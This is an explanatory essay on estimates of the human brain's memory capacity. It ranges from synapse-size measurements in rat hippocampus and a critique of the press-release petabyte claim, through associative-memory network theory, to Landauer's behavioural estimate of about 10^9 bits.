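The Salk Institute's *Upgrading brain storage* (2024), the press release for this paper, quotes the senior author Terrence Sejnowski as saying that the brain can store ten times more information than previously thought. Salk had already announced this in 2016, based on a slightly higher estimate. The release also states that each of the 24 strength categories held between 4.1 and 4.6 bits, but those figures are for one synapse, which can be in any of the 24 categories.

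### Other parts of the hippocampus

*Long-term potentiation expands information content of hippocampal dentate gyrus synapses* (Bromer, Bartol and colleagues, 2018) applied the 2015 method to the dentate gyrus, another region of the rat hippocampus, and tested whether strengthening synapses changes the result. The researchers stimulated the axons on one side of the brain in living rats with rapid bursts of pulses. This produces long-term potentiation, a lasting increase in synaptic strength that researchers use as a laboratory model of learning. The other side served as the control. They examined the tissue half an hour later.

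The control synapses had 6.5 distinguishable sizes, or 2.7 bits, while the stimulated synapses had 12.9, or 3.7 bits. After stimulation, both the smallest and the largest spines were more common, but the total synaptic area along each stretch of dendrite was unchanged, so the growth of some spines offset the shrinking of others.

In the formula, the range of sizes widened from 73-fold to 236-fold, and the median coefficient of variation fell from 0.46 to 0.26. The fall in variation was not statistically significant, with only ten control pairs and eight stimulated pairs. If the variation had stayed at 0.46, the wider range would have raised the capacity from 2.7 bits to about 3.

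The control pairs also undermine the method's starting point. Their coefficient of 0.46 was the same as that of random pairs, so a shared history had no detectable effect on size in this region, yet the formula still gives 2.7 bits. Bromer and colleagues had expected the pairs to match less well here because electrical signals travel poorly from the cell body back into these neurons' dendrites, leaving synapses with less information about when the cell fired. Another possible reason is that the neurons are relatively quiet, so a pair has fewer shared events to record.

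*Long-Term Potentiation Produces a Sustained Expansion of Synaptic Information Storage Capacity* (Samavat, Bartol and colleagues, 2024, preprint) reanalysed the dentate gyrus with the binning method and added rats examined two hours after stimulation. Control synapses had five or six distinguishable sizes, giving a capacity of 2 bits. Stimulated synapses had ten sizes and a capacity of 3 bits after half an hour, and eight sizes and 2.7 bits after two hours. So synaptic capacity changes with stimulation, and it differs by a factor of two between neighbouring regions of one animal's hippocampus.

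Estimates from other mammals and regions are also lower than 4.7 bits. *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal* used published measurements of spines across several species and found 1.9 to 3.4 bits per spine, corresponding to four to ten sizes. Its estimate for the rat hippocampus is 2.7 to 2.8 bits.

### Doubts about the pairs and about size

The sample is small. Bartol and colleagues replied that a result so unlikely to arise by chance, from so few pairs, must reflect a large effect. The pairs do match better than chance would allow, but the 4.7 bits depend on how closely they match, which a test against chance cannot establish. The error that Samavat and colleagues gave for their 24 sizes is more useful here. It gives a range of 19 to 29 sizes, or a maximum of 4.2 to 4.9 bits, so the small number of pairs matters less than the choice of method.

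The pairs were also within a few micrometres of each other. One referee thought that the pairs became less similar with distance, which would suggest that some substance spreading from one synapse to the next helps to set their size. The researchers agreed that there was a weak trend. But if neighbours matched only because of their surroundings, spines on one dendrite should also resemble each other when they contact different axons, and they did not. Another referee asked about synapses from the same axon on different dendrites of one neuron, but the block was too small to contain any.

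Spine head volume is an indirect measure of synaptic strength. It correlates well with the area of the synapse and the number of neurotransmitter packets waiting to be released, and other studies have linked these to strength. But strength also depends on the release probability, the number of receptors and how the synapse behaves during a burst of pulses. Synapses on spine heads of the same volume could differ in any of these.

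Bartol and colleagues cite earlier research which found that release probability was highly correlated among several synapses connecting the same two cortical neurons, but they put the variability in their own size measurements an order of magnitude lower. Ten times their coefficient of variation would be 0.83, which over a 60-fold range leaves about four strengths, or 2 bits. The earlier work measured different cells in a different region, so it doesn't refute the hippocampal figure, but it does suggest that strength is set less precisely than size.

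Two studies of the cortex in 2019 raised the possibility that synapses have only two basic states. A synapse that varied in no other way would hold one bit. Motta and colleagues found that paired synapses in the region that handles touch fell into a small class and a large class. Dorkenwald and colleagues found two broad peaks in synapse size in the visual cortex of mice and proposed that learning switches a synapse between them.

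In the 2024 preprint, Samavat and colleagues answered that there is more structure within the two peaks, because paired synapses in the visual cortex were also similar in size within each peak, which a simple switch would not explain. They therefore expected a capacity above one bit there. They added that many of those pairs were on different dendrites of the same neuron, so they were not comparable with the hippocampal pairs, and that the study had not measured the precision of the pairs. Until someone does, the capacity of cortical synapses, which are probably most of the brain's synapses, remains uncertain.

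Synapses also change size for reasons unrelated to experience. According to *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal*, small spines can vanish within days while large ones last for months or years. If much of a spine's size comes from spontaneous drift, that part stores no information about experience, however precisely it can be measured.

The CA1 pairs limit how much spines in that region can drift independently. Two spines that drifted separately would soon stop matching, and these still matched closely when the researchers fixed the tissue. The dentate gyrus pairs matched no better than chance. Strong drift could explain this, but so could a weak shared history, and a single snapshot cannot distinguish the two.

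Memories could survive such drift if they did not depend on single synapses. *Formation and Maintenance of Robust Long-Term Information Storage* presents a model in which individual spines come and go, but two neurons stay connected or unconnected for much longer than any one spine between them lasts. In such a system, several synapses share one piece of information, so multiplying 4.7 bits by the number of synapses counts it several times.

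Samavat and colleagues call their estimate a lower bound because molecules inside a synapse might store information that isn't reflected in its size. The bound applies to what individual synapses store, and a network may still be able to recall less than its synapses hold.

### Where the petabyte came from

Bartol and colleagues' paper gives no total for the brain. Its plain-language digest says only that earlier figures may have been too low by an order of magnitude, and that researchers need more measurements to confirm this. The petabyte figure comes from the press release, in which Sejnowski said that the new measurements "increase conservative estimates by a factor of 10 to at least a petabyte". The release includes no calculation or synapse count.

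At 4.7 bits each, the usual 10^14 synapses hold only 59 terabytes. A petabyte is 8 × 10^15 bits and would take 1.7 × 10^15 synapses, or about 20,000 for each of 86 billion neurons. That total is more than five times AI Impacts' highest count and 70 per cent above the highest that Merkle found. Scientific American gave the petabyte figure under its headline and a count of 100 trillion synapses in its second paragraph. Together these figures require 80 bits per synapse, 17 times the measurement the article reported.

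The factor of ten applies to the number of synapse sizes. Earlier researchers had sorted these synapses into small, medium and large, and 26 sizes are about nine times as many. But three sizes hold 1.6 bits, so going to 26 only triples the information. According to the press release, synapses had previously been believed to hold one to two bits, which makes the increase between two and five times. Scientific American nonetheless reported that storage in the hippocampus was ten times greater than the three-size model had indicated.

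By "conservative estimates," Sejnowski may have meant the popular figure of 100 terabytes, since ten times that is a petabyte. But that figure assumes one byte per synapse, and using the Salk team's 4.7 bits instead would reduce it to 59 terabytes.

The table applies each measurement to 10^14 synapses, as if every synapse in a human brain were like those in the sample.

| Measurement | Tissue | Sizes | Bits per synapse | Terabytes at 10^14 synapses |
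|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bartol and colleagues | rat CA1 | 26 | 4.7 | 59 |
| Samavat and colleagues | rat CA1 | 24 | 4.1 to 4.59 | 51 to 57 |
| Bromer and colleagues | rat dentate gyrus, control | 6.5 | 2.7 | 34 |
| Bromer and colleagues | rat dentate gyrus, strengthened | 12.9 | 3.7 | 46 |
| Samavat and colleagues, preprint | rat dentate gyrus, control | 5 to 6 | 2 | 25 |
| Samavat and colleagues, preprint | rat dentate gyrus, 30 minutes after strengthening | 10 | 3 | 38 |
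| *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal* | several mammals | 4 to 10 | 1.9 to 3.4 | 24 to 43 |

All of these are well below a petabyte.

*Popular Science*, which attributed the petabyte figure to the press release, warned that synapse size might differ between rats and people, between individuals and between parts of the brain. It also cited another neuroscientist, who had told the *San Diego Union-Tribune* that the new finding might imply three to five petabytes. At 4.7 bits per synapse, that capacity would require 59,000 to 99,000 synapses per neuron. Bartol was more cautious, telling *Scientific American* that a precise measurement of the whole brain's capacity was "still a long way off".

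Multiplying the density of information in tissue by brain volume also gives a total, without requiring a synapse count for the whole brain. *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal* puts the density at 1 to 1.5 × 10^12 bits per cubic centimetre of cortex. At that density, a whole human brain of 1,350 cubic centimetres would hold 170 to 250 terabytes. The real total would be lower, because much of the brain's volume is white matter, which consists mostly of axons and has few synapses.

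## How much a network of synapses can recall

Raw capacity counts every synapse as if the brain could read it individually, but in a network many synapses act on each neuron at once. Theorists have calculated how many bits a network can recover under this restriction, and most of their results are below one bit per synapse.

### Recalling a pattern from part of itself

In an associative memory, a memory is a pattern of neurons that fire together, and the network recalls the whole pattern when something activates part of it. Most models use a principle that the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed in 1949, that the connection between two neurons gets stronger when one repeatedly helps to fire the other.

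A network of six neurons, A to F, is small enough to work through by hand. Each pair has a connection, which is off at first. Storing a pattern switches on the connections between all the neurons active in it. The pattern ABC switches on A–B, A–C and B–C, and the pattern CDE switches on C–D, C–E and D–E. If only A and B are then activated, and any other neuron fires when it gets a signal from both, C fires and the rest get no signal, so the network completes ABC. C also belongs to CDE, but this overlap causes no error yet.

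Recall starts to fail with a third pattern, AEF. Activating A and E now fires F, as it should, but also C, which has a connection to A from the first pattern and one to E from the second. The network recalls ACEF instead of AEF. After a fourth pattern, BDF, even the cue AB fails, because F now gets signals from both A and B. By then 12 of the 15 connections are on. If all 15 were on, any two neurons would activate all the others, and the network could not recall any individual pattern.

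The retrievable capacity of a network of synapses is the number of patterns it can hold before recall errors become too common, multiplied by the bits in each pattern.

### The classic limits

Willshaw, Buneman and Longuet-Higgins analysed on-off synapses like these in 1969. In their network, a pattern in one group of neurons recalls a paired pattern in another group. Suppose each group has n neurons, of which k are active in any pattern, and all n² synapses between the groups exist. Storing one pair switches on k² of them, so it takes about 0.69 n²/k² random pairs to switch on half the synapses, where 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2.

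When a cue arrives, a neuron that should stay silent fires by mistake only if all k of its synapses from the cue happen to be on. The probability of this is 1/2^k. If k is log₂ n, the probability is 1/n, or about one mistake in each recalled pattern. Specifying which k neurons are active takes roughly k log₂ n bits, which is then k². The total is

(0.69 n²/k²) × k² = 0.69 n² bits, or 0.69 bits per synapse

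This limit holds for very large networks with complete cues and very sparse patterns. With a million neurons in each group, only 20 would be active at a time. Counting the bits in each pattern more exactly lowers the estimated capacity to about 0.58 bits per synapse.

The physicist John Hopfield's network of 1982 uses graded strengths. The strength between two neurons is the number of stored patterns in which they were in the same state, minus the number in which they differed. Amit and colleagues calculated in 1985 that such a network of N neurons can recall about 0.138N random patterns. In these patterns each neuron is as likely to be on as off, so a pattern contains N bits. There are about N² connections if each direction counts separately:

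0.138N patterns × N bits ÷ N² connections = 0.138 bits per connection

A network of 1,000 neurons can therefore recall 138 patterns, or 138,000 bits. According to *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia*, storing even a few more patterns can leave the network unable to recall any.

The same example shows that measuring synapses one at a time can overstate how much a network stores. After 138 random patterns, the strengths in Hopfield's network vary enough to carry about 4.6 bits each by Shannon's formula, nearly the same as the 4.7 bits that Bartol and colleagues found in rats. Each pair of neurons shares one strength, so the network has 499,500 strengths, and counting them separately gives 2.3 million bits. But 138 patterns of 1,000 bits determine all the strengths, so together they contain at most 138,000 bits, about one-seventeenth of that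 total.

In 1988 the physicist Elizabeth Gardner calculated how much a network could store with the best possible synaptic strengths, whatever rule produced them. She found that a neuron with N inputs can give the right response, on or off, to every pattern in a set of up to 2N random patterns, which makes 2 bits per synapse. Reaching this limit requires strengths of unlimited precision. A network at the limit also has no tolerance for errors in the cue, so it could hold its patterns but not complete them from fragments.

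Much of the gap between Hopfield's and Gardner's figures comes from Hopfield's simple learning rule. *A Three-Threshold Learning Rule Approaches the Maximal Capacity of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Alemi, Baldassi and colleagues, 2015) describes a rule that comes close to the maximum using only signals available at each synapse. But networks that complete their own patterns are still usually expected to store a fraction of a bit per synapse, which *The storage capacity of Potts models for semantic memory retrieval* describes as widely believed but not proved.

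Some newer models have far higher theoretical capacities. *A Biologically Plausible Dense Associative Memory with Exponential Capacity* (2026) presents a network that can store a number of memories that grows exponentially with its number of hidden neurons, which link the other neurons but are not part of the stored patterns. This capacity is measured in patterns, not bits, and the memories can share components.

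### Information in the connections themselves

A network's synapses may hold information about its stored patterns that never appears in its firing. Fan and Mysore (2024) tried to measure this information directly in *Quantifying information stored in synaptic connections rather than in firing activities*, a preprint they have since revised. They calculated how much information the synaptic strengths carry about a stored pattern in a network with a Hebbian rule like Hopfield's, without simulating recall.

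The information about any one pattern fell roughly in proportion as others were added, so every connection held a little information about every pattern. Larger groups of connections held slightly more information than the total their members held individually. The resulting estimate is that the number of patterns d neurons can store grows as d^1.2, compared with Hopfield's estimate of 0.14d. The new estimate is meant as an upper bound, since recall can only lose information that is already in the connections.

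The evidence for the exponent of 1.2 is weak. It comes from groups of at most 20 connections, where information grew as the 1.1 power of group size, and the 95 per cent confidence intervals (0.99 to 1.16 and 0.97 to 1.14) include 1. If that power were 1, the number of patterns would grow in proportion to d, as in Hopfield's network. If the number of patterns did grow as d^1.2, the bits per connection would also increase without limit as the network got bigger. This is possible in a mathematical model with real-valued strengths, but not in synapses with 26 distinguishable sizes.

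### Why new memories overwrite old ones

Synaptic strengths in Hopfield's network can grow without limit as it stores more patterns, but those of real synapses cannot. *Attractor neural networks with double well synapses* notes that some experiments even suggest a synapse switches between just two strengths. In *Memory capacity of neural network models*, Fusi (2021) recounts that the consequences of limited strengths emerged in the early 1990s, when a team led by Daniel Amit tried to build an associative network on an electronic chip. New memories overwrote old ones so quickly that the chip could store practically nothing.

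Suppose that a synapse has two strengths and an experience sets it to the stronger one. It ends up strong whatever it was before, so any information in its earlier state is gone. If each new memory changes a given synapse with probability q, the share of synapses that still hold a particular memory after t later ones is

q(1 − q)^t ≈ q e^(−qt)

With a large q, the memory starts strong but fades quickly, while with a small q it lasts longer but few synapses record it. Fusi calls this the trade-off between plasticity and stability.

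How many memories survive depends on when a memory counts as lost, usually when its trace can no longer be distinguished from the noise of the others. If q is close to 1, the number of surviving memories grows only as the logarithm of N, the number of synapses. Reducing q to about 1/√N raises the number to √N, but then even a new memory is barely detectable. Fusi reports his 2007 finding with Larry Abbott that giving each synapse m strengths multiplies the number of surviving memories by at most m², or 676 for 26 strengths, and that the number still grows logarithmically with N.

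Synapses might escape the trade-off through internal states that don't affect their strength. In Fusi and colleagues' 2005 cascade model, a synapse has two strengths, but repeated strengthening moves it into states that are harder and harder to reverse. New memories start strong, and the number the network can recall still grows as √N.

Benna and Fusi (2015), in *Computational principles of biological memory*, improved on this by letting fast and slow processes inside each synapse affect each other. They compare the synapse to a row of beakers joined by tubes, each beaker larger than the last and each tube narrower. The level in the first beaker is the synapse's strength. An experience adds liquid to it or removes some, and the change spreads slowly down the row. The large beakers hold a faint trace of the change for a long time and keep pulling the first beaker's level back toward it. In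 this model, the number of memories grows as N/log N, where N is the number of synapses.

The table applies these formulas to the synapses of one neuron and to a whole brain, using natural logarithms. The models do not specify constant factors, so only the differences between rows mean much.

| Synapse | Memories grow as | N = 10^4 | N = 10^14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two strengths, easily changed | log N | 9 | 32 |
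| Two strengths, rarely changed | √N | 100 | 10^7 |
| Cascade of internal states | √N | 100 | 10^7 |
| Linked fast and slow states | N/log N | 1,100 | 3 × 10^12 |

Benna and Fusi estimate a gain of almost 10^7 over earlier models for a human brain, but this leaves out the logarithm. The table includes it, which reduces the gain to about 300,000.

Benna and Fusi's model tolerates coarse internal states, with only two levels for the slowest process, but its performance drops sharply if strengthening and weakening are out of balance. Some of the biology is consistent with the model. Synapses contain more than 1,000 kinds of protein, fewer than a tenth of which are neurotransmitter receptors, and a long run of strengthening makes a synapse harder to weaken. Benna and Fusi proposed testing the model directly by strengthening and weakening one synapse at random about 1,000 times and measuring how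 slowly its strength loses its correlation with earlier values.

These numbers are also generous because they assume an ideal observer who knows every synapse's strength. They count memories, some of which the observer can barely distinguish from noise, so they do not convert directly into bits.

### Counting the bits

Barrett and van Rossum modelled a single neuron that receives a stream of random patterns through n synapses and then has to distinguish those patterns from new ones. A pattern that the neuron always recognises contributes one bit, and one that it recognises no better than chance contributes zero. They added up the contributions of all past patterns, divided by n to get the number of bits per synapse, and searched for the learning rule that maximised the result.

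With few on-off synapses and half of the inputs active in each pattern, the best result was 0.115 bits per synapse. The synapses achieve this by recording only the latest pattern and forgetting the rest. Very sparse patterns gave about 0.034 bits. With many synapses, *Shannon Information Capacity of Discrete Synapses* (2008), a shorter paper by the same two researchers, gives the formula

bits per synapse ≈ 0.075 / √(p(1 − p)n)

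where p is the fraction of inputs that are active. A neuron with 10,000 synapses and half of its inputs active would store 0.0015 bits per synapse, or 15 bits altogether. If 0.5 per cent were active, the formula gives about 0.01 bits. That case lies near the border between the formula for many synapses and the one for few, so the true value is probably between 0.01 and 0.034.

Giving each synapse more possible strengths raises the figure in proportion at first, but the gains then shrink. Even synapses whose strength can grow without limit reach only about 0.11 bits in the same task, so synapses with 26 sizes could not do much better. Van Rossum, Shippi and Barrett (2012) report in *Soft-bound Synaptic Plasticity Increases Storage Capacity* that a gentler limit on strength, which makes strong synapses harder to strengthen further, adds about 18 per cent.

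The task has a larger effect on capacity. When Barrett and van Rossum trained the neuron to give a high output to some patterns and a low output to others, capacity doubled for dense patterns and quadrupled for sparse ones. Willshaw's figure of 0.69 bits is for reproducing a whole pattern, and his network stores at most 0.11 bits on the recognition task.

A six-state version of the cascade model stored more bits than a synapse with two strengths but fewer than an ordinary synapse with six strengths. A design that keeps memories for longer can therefore store less information.

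### From a model network to 10^14 synapses

The next table applies these figures to 10^14 synapses, with the raw capacity at 4.7 bits for comparison.

| Basis | Conditions | Bits per synapse | Terabytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw capacity | every synapse read separately | 4.7 | 59 |
| Gardner | unlimited precision, perfect cues | 2 | 25 |
| Willshaw | very sparse patterns, complete cues | 0.69 | 8.7 |
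| Hopfield | half of the neurons active | 0.138 | 1.7 |
| Barrett and van Rossum | few synapses, half of the inputs active | 0.115 | 1.4 |
| Barrett and van Rossum | two strengths, 10,000 synapses, 0.5 per cent active | 0.01 to 0.034 | 0.13 to 0.43 |
| Barrett and van Rossum | two strengths, 10,000 synapses, half active | 0.0015 | 0.02 |

Hopfield's figure is 34 times smaller than the raw capacity, and the lowest figure is about 3,000 times smaller. Some estimates of the whole brain allow for this loss with a round number. *Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain* takes 5 to 10 raw bits per synapse and divides by ten for redundancy, which leaves about one bit. Multiplying by 10^15 synapses gives 10^15 bits, or 125 terabytes. With 10^14 synapses the total would be 12.5 terabytes, still more than any of the models here gives except Gardner's. Dividing by ten is plausible,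 but nobody derived that factor from a model of recall.

All the models assume random patterns, although much of what people learn resembles what they already know. Fusi defends the assumption by arguing that an efficient brain would store only the new part of an experience, and that this part would look random. If the brain doesn't do this, similar memories will interfere more than the models predict.

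Coding density, the fraction of neurons active in a pattern, is a larger source of uncertainty. Varying it changes Barrett and van Rossum's result about sevenfold even with the number of synapses fixed, and they write that no accurate estimate of coding density exists for the brain. Their model also assumes that a neuron simply adds up its inputs.

The brain is also not one fully connected network. Such a network with 10^14 synapses would have 10 million neurons, and by Hopfield's formula it could recall 1.38 million patterns of 10 million bits each. A million separate networks of 10,000 neurons would have the same number of synapses, but each could recall only 1,380 patterns of 10,000 bits. The total is 1.38 × 10^13 bits in both cases, but the number of memories differs. The million networks hold 1,380 memories if each memory is spread over all of them, and 1.38 billion if each memory is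 stored in a single network.

Real networks are also sparsely connected. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* calculates that a Willshaw network the size of a cubic millimetre of cortex, with a realistic share of the possible connections, has a tiny capacity if its wiring is fixed.

Given these doubts, the models support little more than a rough estimate of 0.1 to 10 terabytes of retrievable capacity. Even that estimate holds only if the brain stores memories in the strength of its synapses.

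### Stores other than synaptic strength

Rewiring is the best-developed alternative. If a neuron can grow a synapse onto any of 100,000 neighbouring cells, the choice of partner could hold up to about 17 bits, many more than the synapse's strength can hold. The choice counts as memory only if it depended on experience.

*Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* gives the example of a Willshaw network of 49 synapses that recalls a pattern of four active neurons when given two of them. After learning, 21 of the synapses are still off. Removing them doesn't affect recall, so the remaining 28 synapses store the same information as the original 49. In larger simulations, networks that kept replacing their unused synapses retained earlier batches of memories that networks with fixed wiring lost.

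Experiments give the idea some support, since synapses appear and disappear in adult animals as they learn. But in the model, a useful connection forms by chance and survives only if the brain replays the memory many times, and learning slows as more synapses become committed. Rewiring is therefore unlikely to explain how an animal remembers something after a single experience.

A synapse's position on the dendrite may matter too. Modelling by Poirazi, Brannon and Mel in 2003 suggested that each branch of a neuron can process its own inputs before the cell combines them, so one neuron would behave like a small network. Capacity would then depend on the number of synapses per branch. In Barrett and van Rossum's formula, going from 10,000 synapses per neuron to 300 per branch raises the bits per synapse almost sixfold. This gain requires branches to act independently and inputs to reach the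 right branch, and it isn't clear how far either happens in a living brain.

Kozachkov, Slotine and Krotov (2025), in *Neuron–Astrocyte Associative Memory*, proposed that memories are stored partly in astrocytes, non-neuronal cells that can each touch more than a million synapses. In their model, the flow of calcium between an astrocyte's fine branches links synapses to one another, and the strengths of those links hold the patterns. The number of memories per neuron rises with the size of the network, whereas in Hopfield's model it stays constant. There is some experimental support for astrocytes having a role in memory. In 2024, researchers reactivated astrocytes that had been active while mice learned to fear a place, and the mice behaved as if they remembered it. This shows that astrocytes can trigger recall, but not that they hold the content of the memory. Nobody has yet measured whether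 calcium links inside an astrocyte are stable or specific enough to store it.

The psychologist C. R. Gallistel has long argued that memories are stored in molecules inside neurons, most recently in *The Physical Basis of Memory* (2021). Animals remember quantities such as durations and distances and calculate with them, and he thinks a change in synaptic strength is a poor way to record a number because many different experiences could produce the same strength. A chain of nucleotides, as in RNA or DNA, could record a number exactly, at two bits per nucleotide. If each of the brain's 86 billion neurons kept a chain of a million nucleotides, its raw capacity would be about 21 petabytes.

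His strongest evidence is an experiment that Johansson and colleagues published in 2014. They stimulated the input fibres of single cells in the cerebellum of ferrets and found that a cell could learn to pause its firing after a particular delay, which is hard to explain by a change in a synapse's strength. In 2018, another group injected RNA from trained sea slugs into untrained ones, which then showed a similarly heightened reflex. But a general increase in sensitivity is much simpler than a memory of a particular event, and a learned delay could also depend on slow chemical reactions in the cell.

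According to Fusi, the molecules known to take part in synaptic change also last only a few hours to a few months, so a lasting record must be copied. Nucleotide chains are easy to copy, which favours Gallistel's proposal. But nobody has found a mechanism that writes a neuron's activity into such a sequence, or one that reads it back fast enough to affect the cell's firing.

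## Landauer's estimate from what people remember

Estimates that start from synapses or molecules depend on knowing where the brain keeps its memories. Thomas Landauer, a psychologist at Bell Communications Research, avoided this problem in 1986 by estimating how much information an adult has kept from experience, regardless of how the brain stores it. Merkle compares memory in this approach to a telephone line that carries messages from the past to the future. An engineer can measure how much a line carries by comparing what goes in with what comes out, without knowing what the cable is made of.

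Landauer wanted only the right order of magnitude, which he thought would be enough to ask how much storage a computer needs to match a person, or whether the brain is more likely to store information in parts of molecules, in synapses, in whole cells or in circuits of cells. He made the estimate in three ways. First, he multiplied the rate at which information enters long-term memory by the length of a life. Second, he also allowed for forgetting, using data on how well people recognise pictures and recall the dates of events in their lives. Third, he worked out how much an adult must know to perform as adults do, for example to use a normal vocabulary. All three results were around 10^9 bits, or 125 megabytes.

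### How fast people store information

To estimate the rate, Landauer analysed his own and other researchers' experiments. Participants read text, looked at pictures, or listened to words, sentences, nonsense syllables and short passages of music. Minutes to days later, the experimenters tested them, often with true-or-false or multiple-choice questions. Such questions detect memories too vague to describe, because a faint sense of familiarity can be enough to choose the right answer.

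They also reward guessing. An intelligent person can answer many questions about a passage without having read it, so the experimenters often compared the participants with a control group who had never seen the material. Suppose that the control group gets 40 per cent of the questions right and the readers get 70 per cent. If the readers know a fraction p of the answers from reading, and do as well as the control group on the rest, then

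0.70 = p + (1 − p) × 0.40

and p is 0.5. Reading the passage gave them half of the answers.

Picture tests need a similar correction. Nickerson, a psychologist who ran an early picture-recognition experiment, pointed out that someone who calls every picture "old" will recognise all the old ones, so the recognition rate means little unless we also know how often the person says "old". In his experiment, 89 per cent of the participants said "new" slightly more often than "old". Making the viewer choose between an old and a new picture shown together removes this bias.

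Landauer converted the scores into bits and divided by the time the participants had spent on the material. According to Merkle, the result was very nearly two bits per second in every condition, whether people were memorising pictures, words or music. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024) gives 13 bits per second as the information rate of speech at a comfortable pace, so a listener who keeps two bits per second keeps about 15 per cent of the information.

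### From a recognition score to bits

Mollica and Piantadosi (2019), in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, explain how Landauer converted recognition into bits. He imagined that memory stores each picture as a random code. In the simplest version, all the codes have the same length, and a picture looks familiar if its code is already in memory. Errors happen when a new picture has, by chance, the same code as an old one. Longer codes make these matches rarer, so we can calculate the code length from the error rate.

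A well-known experiment of this kind can serve as an example. Standing (1973), in *Learning 10,000 Pictures*, describes people who looked at 2,560 photographs and, about a day and a half later, chose the one they had seen from pairs of pictures. They were right about 90 per cent of the time. Someone who remembered nothing would be right half of the time. If the viewers could tell the pictures apart in a fraction p of the pairs and guessed in the rest, then

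0.90 = p + (1 − p) × 0.50

and p is 0.80. In the other 20 per cent of pairs, the new picture looked as familiar as the old one.

In the model, this happens when the code of the new picture matches any of the 2,560 stored codes. If there are M possible codes, the probability that a new picture matches none of them is

(1 − 1/M)^2,560 ≈ e^(−2,560/M)

Setting this to 0.80 gives 2,560/M = 0.223, so M is about 11,500. The base-2 logarithm of 11,500 is 13.5, so each picture needs a code of 13.5 bits, which is within Landauer's range of 10 to 14 bits per item. Two later studies that used his technique with adults and young children also got results in this range.

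Large changes in the score have little effect on the estimated number of bits per picture. With the same 2,560 photographs, a score of 75 per cent would give 11.9 bits and a score of 98 per cent would give 15.9. The logarithm is therefore one reason different experiments seem to agree. The rate per second varies much more, because it depends on how long the experimenter shows each picture. A code of 13.5 bits gives 1.9 bits per second if each picture is shown for seven seconds, but 6.8 if it is shown for two.

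The length of the code also depends on the number of pictures in the experiment. When Standing showed people 10,000 pictures, they chose correctly in 83 per cent of the pairs. They made more errors than the people who saw 2,560, but the same calculation gives them longer codes, of 14.6 bits, because each code must differ from about four times as many others.

A more basic problem is that recognising pictures doesn't require storing a separate code for each one. Memory could keep a checklist with one box for each of the 11,500 possible codes, and tick a box whenever a picture with that code appears. A new picture would land on a ticked box as often as it would have matched a stored code, so the viewer would get the same score. The checklist takes only 11,500 bits, or 4.5 bits per picture, a third of the first result. By the measure that Barrett and van Rossum used for their model neuron, a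 choice between two pictures that is right 90 per cent of the time conveys even less, 0.53 bits.

The test may also miss much of what people remember. If the old picture shows a kitchen and the new one a harbour, a viewer can choose correctly by remembering only that there was a kitchen. Remembering more, such as the colour of the tiles, doesn't affect her score. The 13.5 bits could therefore be too high or too low, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which.

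### A lifetime at two bits per second

A person who lives for 70 years and is awake for 16 hours a day has

70 years × 365 days × 16 hours × 3,600 seconds = 1.47 × 10^9 waking seconds

At two bits per second, this comes to 2.9 × 10^9 bits, or about 370 megabytes. Merkle gives the total as "a few hundred megabytes" and considers it accurate only to within an order of magnitude.

The calculation extends short experiments to a whole life. Its lifetime total is 20,000 times the 146,000 bits needed to code Standing's 10,000 pictures at 14.6 bits each. Standing's groups were small, with ten people for the most vivid photographs and five for each of the other learning tasks, and he told them to concentrate hard because a memory test would follow. People spend much of a normal day among familiar things that they have no reason to memorise. If someone took in new information at the laboratory rate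 for only two hours a day, the total would fall to 3.7 × 10^8 bits, or 46 megabytes.

Multiplying a rate by a lifetime also assumes that people keep for good whatever they still remember after a few days. A simple way to include forgetting is to suppose that a person takes in r bits per year and loses a fixed fraction λ of the stored total each year. After T years, the amount left is

(r/λ) × (1 − e^(−λT))

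Two bits per second comes to 4.2 × 10^7 bits per year. With T = 70, the total depends on the half-life of a memory, the time it takes to lose half of its information:

| Half-life of what people store | Bits left after 70 years | Megabytes |
|---|---|---|
| no forgetting | 2.9 × 10^9 | 370 |
| 35 years | 1.6 × 10^9 | 200 |
| 17.5 years | 1.0 × 10^9 | 124 |
| 5 years | 3.0 × 10^8 | 38 |
| 1 year | 6.1 × 10^7 | 8 |

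The half-lives are illustrations, but they show how slowly people must forget for the total to stay near 10^9 bits. A half-life of 17.5 years means losing about 4 per cent a year.

It is hard to measure such a loss from picture recognition. A group's score on the 2,560 photographs might fall from 90 to 75 per cent over several months. If every code has lost some detail, the codes have shrunk from 13.5 bits to 11.9, a loss of 12 per cent. But if people have forgotten some pictures completely and remember the rest as well as before, the proportion they know has fallen from 80 to 50 per cent, a loss of 38 per cent. The scores are consistent with both explanations, but the second implies a rate of forgetting about three times as high.

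The dates of life events can show forgetting over years or decades, and they are easy to convert into bits. Suppose someone knows only that an event happened in the last ten years. That span contains 20 six-month periods, so narrowing the date to one of them takes log₂ 20, or 4.3 bits. If she can later narrow it only to a two-year period, 2.3 bits remain, and she has lost two. But people can forget a date and still remember the event, and they can work out a date from other facts, such as which house they were living in at the time. So memory for dates may fade faster or more slowly than memory for everything else.

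### What an adult has to know

Landauer's remaining approach was to ask how much information a person would need to do what adults can do, which didn't depend on the speed of learning. For vocabulary, he used a dictionary study to estimate how many words Stanford students knew. In such studies, researchers usually test people on a random sample of entries and multiply the fraction they know by the number of entries in the dictionary.

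He then converted the words into bits with a phonetic code that spells out each word's sounds, and got about 30 to 50 bits per word. Assuming that English has about 50 distinct sounds gives a similar range. Each sound then takes 5.6 bits, so a word of six sounds takes 34 bits and a word of nine takes 51. A more efficient code would use fewer bits, because some sounds are more common than others and many sequences never occur. Mollica and Piantadosi later calculated 43 bits per word from the frequencies of single sounds, but only 16 when they also took the three preceding sounds into account.

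At 50 bits each, the sounds of 40,000 words take up 2 million bits, or 0.2 per cent of Landauer's total of 10^9. Mollica and Piantadosi put his estimate for all knowledge of language at around 10 million bits, which is still only 1 per cent. Most of what an adult knows must therefore be something else, such as facts, faces, places and events, which are much harder to list than words.

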